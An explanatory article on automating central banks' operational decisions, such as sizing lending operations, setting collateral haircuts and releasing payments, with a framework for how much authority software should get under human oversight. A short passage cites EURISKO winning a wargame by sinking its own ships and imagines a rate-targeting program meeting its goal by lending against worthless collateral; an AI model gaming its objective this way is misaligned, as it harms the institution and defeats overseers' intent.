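# Automating operational decisions at central banks, and the oversight it needs

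## What central banks do each day and what automating a decision means

A central bank issues a country's money, holds the accounts through which commercial banks pay one another, and sets the interest rate that most other rates in the economy follow. A committee chooses that rate at a handful of meetings a year. Between meetings, staff make far more small decisions, called operational decisions, to keep the chosen rate in effect in the market, such as how much to lend to banks this morning, which securities to accept in return, when to release a payment, and how much foreign currency to sell. Software already makes some of these decisions by fixed rules, and central banks are now trying out smart contracts, models trained on data, and AI agents for others. The open questions are which decisions are suitable for automation, how much freedom the software should have, and what checks people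 should keep on it.

The United States illustrates the difference between policy and operational decisions. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets rates for the Federal Reserve (the Fed), made a policy decision on October 28, 2026, when it held its target range at 3.75 to 4.00 percent with two of twelve voters dissenting, according to 24 Chasa's *Федералният резерв ще намали броя на заседанията си*. How many Treasury bills (short-term government debt) the Fed buys each month is an operational decision. In December 2025 the committee told the trading desk of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to buy enough of them to keep banks well supplied with money, and the New York Fed's *Statement Regarding Reserve Management Purchases Operations* (2025) left the monthly amounts for the desk to announce. The desk began at $40 billion a month and had cut the pace to $10 billion by May.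 It stopped buying in mid-August, according to Richter's *Warsh Promised Regime Change at the Fed* (2026).

A decision is operational because a committee has delegated it, though, and the committee can take it back. Richter also describes a task force that the Fed's new chairman, Kevin Warsh, set up to advise on the size and composition of the Fed's holdings. The committee will then vote on both.

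### One day of operations

The day starts with a forecast of reserves, the money commercial banks hold in accounts at the central bank and use to pay each other. Much of what moves reserves has nothing to do with monetary policy. Reserves fall when people withdraw banknotes, and also when they pay taxes, which moves money from their banks' reserves to the government's account at the central bank. The European Central Bank (ECB) calls such items autonomous factors. Its *Weekly publication of estimates of average liquidity factors* (2004) explains that since June 2000 the ECB has published a forecast of them with each of its regular lending operations, so that banks can bid sensibly. Some items are known in advance, as the IMF's *Liquidity Forecasting Part II* points out, and the rest have to be forecast statistically. In a review of 2001, the ECB found that 52 percent of its forecasts had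 missed by less than €1 billion. Errors can also be large because the flows themselves are large. Perli (2026), in *Reflections on the Early Days of Reserve Management Purchases*, notes that the Fed's liabilities other than reserves have risen by as much as about $250 billion on certain days.

The central bank sets the size of the day's open market operation to match the gap between the reserves that banks want and the reserves they are likely to have. The operation adds or removes reserves, either by lending against collateral or by buying or selling securities. Central banks also run standing facilities, which are lending or deposit services that banks can use on request, in amounts they choose and on terms announced in advance.

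Lending requires collateral, and staff or software must value it. The central bank deducts a percentage, called the haircut, from the collateral's market value to protect itself against a fall in price. With a haircut of 4 percent, a bond worth €100 million supports a loan of €96 million. If the bond's price drops to €97 million, it supports only €93.1 million, and the borrower receives a collateral call for the €2.9 million shortfall. The central bank must decide which assets to accept, what haircut each should carry, which price to use and how large a shortfall to tolerate before making a call.

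In a real-time gross settlement (RTGS) system, large payments between banks settle one by one and are final. A payment settles if the paying bank's account, plus any credit the central bank grants for the day, covers it; otherwise it waits in a queue. The central bank decides the order of the queue, how much credit to grant within the day and when to make its own payments. Banks make similar decisions about their own payments, and when reserves are less plentiful, some delay payments until late in the day.

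Many central banks also trade currency to invest their foreign reserves, serve the government or, more rarely, influence the exchange rate. Somebody has to choose the counterparty, split the order into pieces and decide when to trade each piece.

### How the supply of reserves steers the overnight rate

Banks with too few reserves at the end of the day borrow overnight from banks with too many, and most central banks target the interest rate on these loans. How that rate responds to the quantity of reserves depends on whether reserves are scarce or ample.

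In a scarce system the central bank supplies about as much as banks need for payments and legal requirements, and no more. Two standing facilities bracket the market: the central bank lends overnight at a rate *l* and takes deposits at a lower rate *d*. A bank that ends the day short must pay *l*, and a bank with a surplus earns *d*. If *p* is the probability of ending short, an extra euro of reserves is worth

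*r* = *p* · *l* + (1 − *p*) · *d*,

and in the textbook model the overnight rate settles there. Take a lending rate of 4 percent, a deposit rate of 2 percent and a target of 3 percent. Banks need €50 billion and have it, *p* is one half, and the overnight rate is 3 percent. Now companies pay €1 billion in taxes that the forecast missed. Suppose *p* rises to 0.7: the rate goes to 3.4 percent. No bank can repair this by borrowing from another, since that only moves the shortage around. The central bank has to put the billion back, for instance by buying securities and crediting the seller's account, the method that the St. Louis Fed's *A New Frontier* (2019) describes for the years when American reserves were scarce.

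In an ample system, the central bank supplies so many reserves that *p* is close to zero, and the overnight rate sits near whatever the central bank pays on reserves. Ihrig, Senyuz and Weinbach (2020) explain in *Implementing Monetary Policy in an "Ample-Reserves" Regime* that a bank has little reason to lend to another bank for less than it can earn at the Fed. They draw banks' demand for reserves as a curve that is steep when reserves are scarce and almost flat when they are plentiful. On the flat part, routine changes in the quantity of reserves no longer control the rate, so the Fed moves it by changing the interest it pays on them.

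In April 2026, for example, tax payments raised the US Treasury's account at the Fed to a peak of $1.04 trillion, and reserves fell by roughly $300 billion, about a tenth of the total. *Reserve Management and the Fed's System Open Market Account* (Perli, 2026) reports that rates on overnight loans against securities (repo rates) rose modestly on the tax date and gave back most of the rise the next day. Keeping rates this steady took preparation, and the desk had been buying $40 billion of bills a month since December, based on a forecast for four months ahead. The New York Fed's *The Implementation of Reserve Management Purchases to Maintain Ample Reserves* (2026) acknowledges that market conditions in December did not call for that pace.

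Nobody knows exactly where the flat part of the curve ends. Responses to the Fed's March 2026 survey of nearly 100 banks implied that a modest further decline in reserves could raise overnight rates substantially. Something similar happened in September 2019, when several small pressures, including routine Treasury settlements, arrived together, according to Money and Banking's *The Fed's Reserve Management Revisited*. The two systems pose different problems for anyone automating these operations. A mistake of a billion can show up in the overnight rate the same day if reserves are scarce, but if they are ample, an operation of the wrong size may leave the rate unchanged. The rate is therefore a poor way to detect errors until reserves reach the steep part of the curve, and by then the warning comes late.

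### Four kinds of automation

Programs that make operational decisions do so in different ways, and how a program decides affects whether a person can work out beforehand what it will do.

A **fixed rule** is a formula or condition that people wrote down. The Fed reinvests every dollar of principal it receives from its mortgage-backed securities in Treasury bills, lately about $15 billion a month, so the inflow determines the purchase. The ECB has published a formula for sizing its main lending operation. *How to calculate the benchmark* calculates an October 2014 allotment from the forecast of autonomous factors, the reserves that other operations would supply and the size of the loan about to mature. The ECB did not always treat such arithmetic as binding. In 2001 it told banks that the published forecasts helped them assess its decisions but that nobody could predict those decisions mechanically.

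A **smart contract** is a program on a shared ledger that executes when preset conditions are met. Unlike an ordinary rule, it both computes the result and moves the money or collateral. Its behaviour can be read from its code, with two reservations. First, it may rely on data from outside the ledger, such as bond prices, and it executes on whatever figure arrives, right or wrong. Second, contracts call on one another. *Project Pine* (2025), a report on a prototype built with the New York Fed by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, warns that an error in one workflow could spread at once across the whole ledger.

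With a **model learned from data**, people choose the form and the training data, and a fitting procedure sets the parameters. People can work out in advance what a regression with five coefficients will do, but the designers of a large neural network can only test it on cases and observe the results. Even a simple model can mislead when current conditions no longer resemble the data. In late 2025 the Fed's statistical estimate of the slope of reserve demand stayed at a benign level while repo rates and several other indicators showed reserves tightening. Perli suspects that the after-effects of that year's federal debt-limit episode, among other things, had held the estimate down. Staff were watching several indicators because a single estimate can mislead in this way. A program that sized purchases on the slope alone would not have responded to the tightening.

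An **AI agent** plans and carries out several steps with digital tools. Bell, Gadanecz and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and human capital*, contrast agents with "copilots", the language-model assistants that central bank staff already use. In one of their examples, a copilot helps an employee check the central bank's own transactions, whereas an agent checks them with minimal oversight. People cannot know in advance exactly what an agent will do, because its sequence of steps is not fixed until it runs. They can test it, but only in situations somebody has thought of. *From Prompts to Payments*, an article on agents that manage cash in wholesale payment systems, describes it as encouraging that the agents behaved prudently without special training. It still recommends keeping people in the loop, because the models are opaque and may face events unlike any they have encountered.

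### Four degrees of authority

How much a program may do without a person is a separate matter from what kind of program it is. In the scarce system described above, banks need €50 billion and the morning forecast is that they will have €46 billion. Whichever kind of program does the calculation, the result is a lending operation of €4 billion.

| Degree of authority | What the software does | What a person does |
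|---|---|---|
| Advises | Displays the forecast and suggests €4 billion | Chooses the size and enters the order |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the complete order and holds it | Approves, changes or rejects it |
| Acts within limits | Launches the operation, because €4 billion is below a cap of €5 billion | Decides any case above the cap |
| Acts alone | Launches the operation at whatever size it computes | Watches, and can halt the system |

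Suppose a misplaced decimal point turns €4 billion into €40 billion. If the software only advises, the error takes effect only if an employee types in ten times the usual figure. If an employee approves the software's orders, one click is enough, and people who have approved two hundred correct orders in a row may not look closely at the next one. If the software acts without approval, a cap stops the error even if nobody notices it, but without a cap the software offers the market €40 billion.

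Limits guard against very large errors but do little about small, repeated ones, so a smaller error reverses part of that ranking. If a fault in the forecast makes every operation €0.5 billion too large, the error never triggers the cap, but a person who knows the market may notice the drift.

A central bank can give any kind of program any degree of authority. A formula may act alone for years, as the one that calculates interest on accounts does, while an AI agent may only advise. The BIS outlines a similar range for smart contracts, with some actions automatic, some automatic within a threshold and some left to people. It seems sensible to ask for more predictability as authority grows, because a person who reviews each order can compensate for a model that nobody can interpret, but nobody reviews each order when software acts alone.

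### Why a central bank's mistake is different

Trading firms have automated decisions like these for decades. Much of their experience applies to central banks, but central banks differ from trading firms in three ways that limit how far it applies.

A central bank can create money, so a shortage of funds will not stop a faulty program from buying too much. A trading firm making the same error would eventually be stopped by the limits of its credit lines, margin requirements and capital, but a central bank pays by crediting the seller's account with new reserves. Banks can pass these reserves among themselves, but they can change the total only by dealing with the central bank. An operational error will not make a central bank run out of its own currency, and the central bank can often correct the quantity with an opposite operation the next day. The harm falls mainly on interest rates, markets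 and the banks it trades with.

Investors also look for policy signals in a central bank's trades, as they do in its statements. In June 2026, some analysts saw a message in one new sentence about ample reserves in the FOMC's statement. *NY Fed official plays down new FOMC language on ample reserves system* (Derby, 2026) quotes the New York Fed's director of money markets calling it "clean-up language". *NY Fed says the desk plans to conduct approximately USD 17bln*, a Newsquawk newswire item, reports that traders take no signal from reinvestments but have treated the start or suspension of reserve management purchases as a clue to the desk's view of the market. Perli has had to tell audiences that these purchases do not change the stance of policy. If software bought an extra $20 billion of bills by mistake, the central bank would have to explain to investors that the purchase was an error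 and carried no message about policy.

Lastly, a central bank's payments are final. An exchange can sometimes cancel a trade made at an obviously wrong price, but a payment that has settled in an RTGS system stands, and other banks may have used the money for their own payments within minutes. A trading firm's payments through the same system are just as final, but the central bank operates the system and issues the money in it, and other institutions rely on that finality to know what they own. If the central bank sends €400 million to the wrong bank, it can ask for the money back or arrange a return payment, but reversing the entry on its own authority would cast doubt on every other payment in the system.

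## How far central banks have gone

By late 2026 many central banks were using artificial intelligence to read, draft and forecast. As far as public sources show, the software that makes operational decisions by itself still follows fixed rules. In India, for instance, an automatic sweep lends to banks or takes their deposits at the end of the day, based on balances the banks have set. Smart contracts for central bank operations exist as prototypes, and AI agents that can move a central bank's money are still limited to experiments and plans.

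| Function | Central bank | Kind of automation | Degree of authority | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinvesting principal from mortgage-backed securities | Federal Reserve | Fixed rule | The rule sets the amount and the desk buys | Regular use |
| End-of-day lending and deposits | Reserve Bank of India | Fixed rule | Acts alone, on balances that banks set | Daily use |
| Judging how close reserves are to scarcity | Federal Reserve | Model learned from data | Advises | Regular use |
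| Forecasting demand for banknotes | Bank of Canada | Model learned from data | Advises | In use |
| Scanning market news for managers of foreign reserves | Members of a working group of ten | AI tools, including summarisers | Advises | Mostly experimental |
| Settling a monetary policy operation on a shared ledger | Swiss National Bank | Shared ledger | None by itself | First done in June 2024 |
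| Market operations and collateral | New York Fed, with the BIS (Project Pine) | Smart contract | Ranges from automatic to human decision | Prototype |
| Detecting money laundering | BIS Innovation Hub (Project Aurora) | Model learned from data | Advises | Tested; first phase ended in 2023 |
| Managing cash in a payment system | None (research) | AI agent | None over real money | Experiment |
| Tasks in payments | Central Bank of Kenya | AI agent | Undecided, under human oversight | Under discussion |

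The Swiss National Bank was the first central bank to conduct a monetary policy operation on a shared ledger, according to the trade publication Central Banking. Such a ledger changes where an operation settles and can run smart contracts, but staff can still choose the operation's size and price as before, so using one does not show that a central bank has automated those decisions.

### What the surveys counted

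The broadest survey comes from the Irving Fisher Committee (IFC), a network of central bank statisticians that the BIS hosts. *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 60 jurisdictions, 48 percent of them in Europe, collected between September and November 2024. About 88 percent of respondents used generative AI, mainly to produce text and code. Only a quarter had several AI applications in full production, though the report's text describes this figure as a share of applications rather than respondents. Twelve percent had no AI project, and the rest had pilots or a few small applications.

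Most of these projects had little to do with operational decisions. Economic modelling and sentiment analysis made up 32 percent of the reported uses, search tools and chatbots 30 percent, and data work such as spotting outliers 22 percent. In payments, respondents expected a lot from AI but reported few projects. The report's charts sort the projects under eight headings, including monetary policy, payments and statistics, but none for market operations, collateral or foreign reserves. A central bank that used a model to size its lending operations would probably have had to count it under monetary policy, along with inflation forecasts.

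The committee returned to the subject on October 28, 2026, with *AI readiness in central banks* (Cova, 2026), which links the growing interest in AI to the wide range of activities it could support. Central Banking's *Artificial intelligence*, a page of headlines from the same autumn, lists a BIS survey that found widespread adoption, continuing worries about cybersecurity and privacy, and a preference for OpenAI's models. That preference extends to the wider financial sector. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed firms and public authorities between October 2025 and January 2026 for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (CCAF, 2026), and 69 percent of respondents relied on OpenAI, according to Global News. Relying on one supplier is a modest risk when central banks use its models for drafting and research. If they used the models in daily operations, however,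 an outage or a faulty update could disrupt several banks at once.

The Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum (OMFIF), a think tank for central banks and public investors, convened a working group on managing foreign reserves. Its members were ten central banks from Europe, Africa, Asia and Latin America that manage roughly $6.5 trillion, according to NDTV. OMFIF's *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* reports that most of them were trying AI only in low-risk tasks, such as scanning market news, flagging anomalies and summarising reports, and kept it away from decisions with financial, reputational or political consequences. The members with the most advanced uses were also the most worried, chiefly about cybersecurity and models that misread unusual situations. In a separate OMFIF survey in 2025, 61 percent of central banks said AI was not yet supporting their operations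 in any meaningful way.

That 61 percent isn't directly comparable with the IFC's 88 percent because the two surveys asked different things. A central bank counts as a user of generative AI if its economists draft code with it, even if its foreign reserve managers have never used it. Figures for single departments also show uneven use. Of 48 central banks that described their risk departments for Central Banking's *Benchmarks data reveals AI use gap in risk management*, 39.6 percent used no AI there, and the others used it mostly for research, drafting and transcription.

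Survey figures also go out of date quickly. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* shows that the share of authorities supervising commercial banks that use AI rose from 24.2 percent in the 2025 edition of one benchmark to about three quarters of 35 respondents in 2026. The IFC's answers from 2024 therefore probably understate how many central banks use AI today. They may still be a fair guide to what the tools do, since the supervisors' most common use was summarising.

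### Models that inform an operation without deciding it

Learned models can affect operations when staff base their operational decisions on the models' forecasts. Central banks now routinely use such models for forecasting. In a 2026 benchmark with 31 respondents, most economics departments had added machine learning to their traditional models, according to Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI*.

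One of the better-documented examples is in policy analysis rather than operations. Since late 2022, ECB staff have used a machine learning model with about 60 indicators when they prepare policy decisions. Investor.bg's *AI принуждава централните банки да преосмислят инфлацията и лихвените проценти* reports that the model pointed to upside risks for core inflation in the second and fourth quarters of 2025, and that core inflation then came out about 0.2 percentage points above the official projections. Two correct warnings are little evidence of the model's reliability, and a fair test would also count its false alarms.

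**Forecasts of reserves** would be easier to test, because the central bank learns the true figure within about a day and can score a model a couple of hundred times a year. The ECB's 2001 review of its own forecasts shows the kind of record a machine-learning model would have to beat. The comparison would have to cover the same days, since reserves are much harder to forecast on tax dates and holidays than on ordinary days.

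**Forecasts of banknote demand** feed into the forecast of reserves. *21% of surveyed banks, institutions implementing/developing AI*, by Wadhwa, cites India's Economic Survey as saying that the Bank of Canada uses AI for these forecasts. It gives no figure for their accuracy. Suppose staff in a system with scarce reserves expect the public to withdraw €2 billion before a holiday, and a machine-learning model forecasts €2.6 billion. If they accept the model's figure, the day's lending operation grows by €0.6 billion. The forecast is only advice, but if staff paste it into the sizing formula every morning without changing it, in practice it determines the size of the operation.

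The National Bank of Ukraine bought access to ChatGPT in February 2026 and says it does not rely on AI to prepare its inflation forecasts. However, its staff used language models to classify more than 10,000 records of Russian attacks by the type of facility hit. From these data they estimated that attacks on warehouses would add 0.7 percentage points to inflation in 2026, and the estimate went into the bank's October Inflation Report, according to UA.News' *The National Bank spent $63,000 on a corporate ChatGPT account*. Employees check the results. How well they check matters more than whether the AI's role is labelled "advisory", because a classification error they miss could reach an official document that markets read.

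**Detection of unusual payments** has produced the most striking published figures. Project Aurora, run by the Nordic centre of the BIS Innovation Hub, used machine learning and network analysis to look for money laundering. According to Fintech News, its first phase showed that these methods could detect up to three times more of the complex laundering schemes and cut false positives (legitimate payments flagged by mistake) by up to 80 percent. Aurora looked for criminal schemes, but the operator of an RTGS system must also watch for typing errors, broken software and stolen credentials, which leave different traces.

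How much authority such a detector could have depends largely on its false positives. In an RTGS system that handles 100,000 payments a day, a detector that wrongly flags one in a thousand would raise about 100 false alarms a day. If it only alerts staff, they have to review those alerts. If it can hold payments by itself, it delays legitimate payments, some of which the receiving banks were counting on to make their own. An 80 percent cut in false positives would leave about 20 a day, which is still awkward when a single payment can run to hundreds of millions.

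Central banks are also exploring or using generative AI to monitor payment systems, according to the Irving Fisher Committee's *Data science in central banking* (2026).

AI agents have appeared first in central bank research. In November 2026, *MaRCo@BIS* (Perez-Cruz, 2026) presented a set of tools that lets an ordinary coding agent do econometric analysis for central bankers. The agent works from written workflow files, a checked dictionary of standard model specifications and a tested reference library. If it makes a mistake, an economist can discard the faulty table.

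### What central banks say they will allow

In April 2025 Bell and colleagues wrote that agents could transform central banks' workflows over the next decade, and they expected human oversight to remain essential. The copilots and agents they described were scenarios for planning staffing and training, meant to show how uncertain the path of AI is. Agustín Carstens, the former head of the BIS, has said that central banks are lagging behind on technology and has urged them to consider their role in a future with AI agents, according to headlines in Central Banking.

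The Central Bank of Kenya has been more specific than most about where it might use AI agents. Its director of research, Robert Mudida, said in November 2026 that the bank was considering them in areas such as payments and would keep human oversight of the decisions. He saw great opportunities and great dangers, "so we are going slowly", allAfrica reported. The bank is also exploring more than 300 other AI applications, including a chatbot it is testing, and its researchers already use AI to estimate the current state of the economy for the committee that sets rates. Using agents in payments could mean anything from answering a bank's question about a delayed transfer to releasing the transfer, and these tasks need very different safeguards.

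The National Bank of Serbia allows its staff to use AI tools only to a limited extent and under mandatory human control, and forbids AI to make any decision with financial or legal consequences. These rules are set out in an internal act, according to a July 2026 report by BizPortal, which relays the bank's statements from another outlet. Almost every operational decision has financial consequences, so the ban covers nearly all of them. A learned model that held back a suspicious payment by itself would break the rule, but an employee could presumably use a learned forecast to decide the size of an operation, even if the employee always followed it. A ban of this sort requires a person to make the final decision but does not restrict how much a model influences it.

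The same act also bars AI from processing confidential data, and for operations this may be the tighter restriction. A program cannot size a lending operation, value a bank's collateral or order a payment queue without using individual banks' data. Other central banks have similar limits. The National Bank of Ukraine gives external AI services only public information, and three quarters of the IFC's respondents restricted AI tools, mostly to protect confidentiality. Some allowed confidential data only in separate systems on their own premises, often with no internet connection. A central bank that wants to use a learned model in its operations will therefore probably have to run the model itself, which takes money and specialists. Around half of the IFC's respondents in emerging markets expected to spend at least 5 percent of their budgets on AI within three years, compared with less than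 a quarter in advanced economies. Yet respondents overall ranked a skills shortage among the main obstacles.

OMFIF's working group stated its position without adopting an internal act. NDTV quoted one participant as saying, "AI helps us see more, but decisions must remain with people." The group mainly feared that AI could speed up a crisis, through the markets in which central banks trade more than through the banks' own software. If private traders' models react alike and sell together, a central bank might have minutes to respond instead of the days it once had. A person who must approve every order may be too slow for such a market, which could eventually weaken the group's rule that people make the decisions.

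### Whether any learned model acts alone

None of these surveys and statements identifies a central bank that lets a machine-learning model or an AI agent size an open market operation, set a haircut, make a collateral call, release a queued payment or trade currency without human involvement. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because OMFIF's group had only ten members, the IFC's categories would not have singled out such a system, and neither organisation asked central banks to list the decisions that software makes without approval.

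Central banks also have good reasons to keep quiet about some systems. Criminals who know how a payment filter works can evade it, and traders who can predict a central bank's currency orders can profit at its expense. A central bank may also use a learned model that it did not build. If it buys currency through a dealer's trading algorithm, the dealer may have fitted that algorithm to data, but a list of the central bank's AI projects would not include it.

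A lack of public reports is stronger evidence against automation for some functions than for others. A lending facility that ran on a smart contract would be hard to keep secret, because borrowing banks would need to know its terms and connect to its ledger. But central banks calculate the size of operations, screen payments and time currency trades internally, and outsiders see only the results. For these functions, the public record cannot rule out that a learned model already acts alone somewhere, perhaps within limits and under a name such as "filter" or "execution tool".

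## Choosing which decisions to automate, and how far

The National Bank of Serbia's ban on AI decisions with financial consequences is easy to apply, but it treats an overnight deposit of a bank's spare cash the same as an emergency loan to a failing bank. A central bank that wants to treat the two differently needs criteria for telling them apart. It also needs a way to decide from those criteria whether software may advise, act after approval, act within limits or act alone.

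### Six criteria for AI in a financial authority

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, proposed six criteria for judging where financial authorities can use AI. Jon Danielsson is an economist at the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann is one at the Bank of Canada. They put each criterion as a question:

- Data: is there enough for the system to learn from, or do influences that no dataset contains also matter?
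- Mutability: are the rules fixed, or does the authority rewrite them in response to events?
- Objectives: can people give the system a clear goal and check its actions against that goal?
- Authority: could one official make the decision, must a committee approve it, or do many institutions have to settle it together?
- Responsibility: can the authorities detect misbehaviour and hold a human being responsible for the damage?
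- Consequences: would a mistake be small, large but manageable, or catastrophic?

Routine work and crises differ sharply in how much data they provide. A central bank that lends every working day adds about 250 cases a year to its records, whereas the typical OECD country has a systemic financial crisis one year in 43. On objectives, Danielsson and Uthemann cite EURISKO, a 1980s program that won a naval wargame by sinking its own slowest ships, which nobody had thought to forbid. A program told only to keep the overnight rate at 3 percent could similarly succeed by lending against worthless collateral. Danielsson and Uthemann framed their question about responsibility around private firms' AI. For a central bank's own software, the question becomes whether a named person is accountable for the result.

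The paper grades seven kinds of task on these criteria, and the grades for failing banks are the most useful for operations. When a small bank fails, the objective is clear, mostly one authority decides, and a mistake has moderate consequences. The failure of a large bank involves complex objectives, several authorities, rules that may change, and severe consequences. A central bank should therefore grade the situation as well as the function, since a function such as "lending to a bank in trouble" covers both small and large banks.

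The criteria need some adapting. Danielsson and Uthemann wrote them for systems that learn, but a fixed rule, such as a formula for dividing up an auction, needs no training data and works the first time. They wrote mainly about regulation and crises, so their criteria do not cover how quickly somebody must act or how traders will interpret the action. Danielsson and Uthemann also do not say how to combine the grades.

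### Questions particular to operations

**Can the central bank undo the act?** An act can be final in law and still have little lasting effect. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) introduced its end-of-day sweep in August 2020 and lets each bank reset its minimum and maximum balance until 11:30 pm. A deposit settles immediately, and the RBI accepts no request to cancel it. But under a change the RBI (2023) announced, swept amounts return on the next calendar day, even at weekends. If a fault sweeps ₹1 billion too much, and the bank has to borrow it back overnight at half a percentage point more than the deposit earns, the mistake costs about ₹13,700.

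A mistaken collateral call, by contrast, can have lasting effects even if the central bank withdraws it within the hour. If the borrower has already sold bonds to meet the call, the sale stands and so does its effect on the price. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a paper on governance, warns that rollback may be impossible when an agent's actions are irreversible. It is useful to ask what harm would remain the next morning if the central bank reversed everything it could.

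How far a central bank can automate a decision depends partly on how fast it must be made. Staff can spend a week reviewing a collateral haircut, but they cannot review each of 100,000 payments a day. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, share the OMFIF working group's fear that AI will speed up crises, and argue that waiting for a person could make them worse. They base this prediction on the advantage a bank gains by running first. They also argue that AI is least reliable in a crisis, because each crisis differs from those in the data. Removing the person would therefore speed up the response but leave it to a system with too little relevant data. A central bank can partly avoid this dilemma if people approve in advance the conditions under which a facility will open automatically (a triggered facility).

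**How large is the action relative to the market?** An order for €500 million is 0.5% of a day's turnover in a market that trades €100 billion a day, but 25 days' turnover in a bond that trades €20 million a day. A cap set only in euros can therefore be too loose for one security and too tight for another.

**Will investors read the decision as a signal about policy?** The Project Pine prototype could change interest rates and open new lending facilities within seconds, but the BIS left out tools for signalling or communication. Somebody would still have had to explain those changes to the public. A practical test is whether the central bank's press office would want to know about the decision beforehand.

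**Can participants predict the decision and profit from it?** VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence as a central banker*, a 2020 column that imagines a "Bank of England Bot", argues that firms that deal repeatedly with a system with fixed objectives can reverse-engineer it. Adding randomness helps only a little, because firms can also estimate the probabilities, and because supervision has to be transparent and fair. The column concedes that people accept some ambiguity in monetary policy. For operations, whether randomness is acceptable depends on the task. A central bank can randomize the timing of its currency orders, but it could hardly make collateral calls at random, since every borrower expects the same treatment.

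### From criteria to a degree of authority

Starting with all four degrees of authority and ruling some out at each step is safer than combining the answers into a total score. With a total score, ample data could make up for a catastrophic consequence.

1. Split the decision into parts that people could decide separately, such as the size of an auction and its division among bidders.
2. Establish who may make each part of the decision today. If one official may, all four degrees remain open. If only a committee may, software can carry out what the committee decided or prepare a proposal for it. If several institutions must agree, software can only advise.
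3. Describe the worst plausible mistake. If the central bank could not undo it before it did serious harm, a person must approve the act in advance.
4. Check the data, the rules and the objective. Poor data rule out a learned model but may leave room for a fixed rule. If nobody can write down the objective, software can only advise.
5. Compare the time available with the time a person needs to review the case. If step 3 requires a person and there is no time for one, people must approve the conditions beforehand or accept the delay.
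6. Use size, signal value and predictability to set the limits within which software may act.
7. Name the person who answers for the result, and set a date for going through the steps again.

Other frameworks support the third step. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), which concerns critical infrastructure, also has control pass to a person before a high-consequence decision takes effect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching oversight of AI agents to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action, and relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable.

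Earned autonomy is sensible but easy to misuse. Danielsson and Uthemann's 2025 brief describes an AI version of the Peter principle, the observation that organisations promote people until they reach a job they cannot do. People come to trust a system on simple tasks and then give it harder ones. Two hundred good allotments on ordinary mornings justify giving a system more authority over allotments on ordinary mornings. They are little evidence of how it would perform on the last day of the year, when banks' demand for reserves can be quite different, and no evidence of how well it would set collateral haircuts.

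### Four decisions

The table applies all eleven questions to four decisions. The answers are typical ones, and a particular central bank's rules could change them.

| Question | Sweeping an end-of-day balance | Allotting an auction | Changing a haircut | Lending to a failing bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough data? | Yes | Yes, for ordinary days | Ample on prices, little on stress | Very little |
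| Stable rules? | Yes | Yes | Mostly | May change during the crisis |
| Clear objective? | Yes, the bank states it | Mostly | Two that can conflict | Several that conflict |
| Who has authority? | Staff, under standing terms | The trading desk | A committee or senior official | Often several institutions |
| Who is responsible? | The bank for its limits, the central bank for the software | The head of the desk | Whoever approves the change | Often unclear |
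| Worst mistake | Small for most banks | Moderate | Large | Severe |
| Can the central bank undo it? | Yes, the next day | Largely | Only on paper, once banks have sold | Hardly |
| Time available | Minutes | Minutes to hours | Usually days or weeks | Hours, or a weekend |
| Size against the market | Usually small | Large if reserves are scarce | Large for some issuers | Varies |
| Policy signal? | No | Sometimes | Yes, if it singles out an issuer | Yes |
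| Can participants exploit it? | Hardly | Somewhat | Yes, by selling first | Yes, by taking more risk beforehand |
| **Verdict** | **Acts alone** | **Acts within limits** | **Acts after approval** | **Advises** |
| **Deciding criterion** | **Clear objective** | **Size against the market** | **Policy signal** | **Authority** |

The sweep can run unattended because its objective is clear. The bank has set the balance it wants and the central bank has announced the terms, so no one needs to make a judgment late at night. However, Free Press Journal's *Glitch In RBI's ASISO System* reports a fault in the Indian sweep that affected banks' lending to and borrowing from the central bank. Such a fault can affect many banks on the same night, so they need to be able to place bids by hand.

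Sweeps that also lend should also alert a person when a bank has borrowed on perhaps three evenings, because the central bank may by then be supporting a failing bank. A bank that is losing deposits ends each day short, and without an alert the software would lend to it every evening, against collateral, without anyone asking why.

**The auction** involves deciding how much to offer and how to divide it among bidders. Software can do the division alone because it is arithmetic. Suppose the central bank offers €4 billion and fills the bids with the highest interest rates first. If the top bids add up to €3.5 billion, those banks get all they asked for, and two banks that each bid for €1 billion at the next rate receive €0.25 billion each. Software should choose the €4 billion total only within limits, because a wrong total can move the overnight rate, and the limits should be tighter when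 reserves are scarce. An opposite operation the next day can correct the total, but it does not compensate a bank that paid too much for its reserves. Bidders who can work out the total beforehand also know how much competition they face and may bid lower, which is a reason to publish the method but perhaps not every input.

**Changing a haircut** should require a person's approval, mainly because investors may read the change as a judgement on the issuer. Requiring approval causes little difficulty when there are days to decide. Applying a haircut that people have already set is a separate, much easier task. In Project Pine, the central bank set the haircuts, and the contracts valued the collateral and called for more when it fell short.

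Software should only advise on **lending to a failing bank**. Data are scarce and the objectives conflict, but even an excellent model would lack the authority to decide. A rescue may redistribute wealth or require a change in the law, and Danielsson argues in *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* that both need a democratic legitimacy that AI does not have. This argument is weaker for a small bank, where the central bank may be able to decide alone. Even then, somebody has to judge whether the bank is insolvent or only short of cash, which depends on the value of loans that have no market price. Project Pine's designers were similarly cautious and did not have their contracts automatically sell a defaulting bank's collateral, because a central bank would deal with that bank directly.

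### When a technical parameter carries policy

Raising a haircut to protect a central bank from losses can push down the price of the collateral. Suppose banks have pledged €50 billion of one country's bonds at a haircut of 4 percent and have borrowed the full €48 billion that the bonds support. The bonds' prices start to swing, and a risk model calculates a new haircut of 10 percent. At that haircut, the same bonds support only €45 billion, so the banks must repay €3 billion or find other collateral. Some of them sell the bonds to raise the money. The sales push prices down, and the model uses the new prices to calculate a haircut of 14 percent.

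Danielsson and Uthemann distinguish exogenous risk, which statisticians measure from past prices, from endogenous risk, which arises from the way market participants react to one another. AI is very good at measuring exogenous risk. In the example, a growing part of the risk is endogenous, and the model's recommendation helped to create it. Meanwhile the government pays more to borrow, and in a currency union voters in the other member countries will have opinions on whether it should. How much of this to accept in exchange for a safer loan is a policy question, even if the haircut appears in a technical annex.

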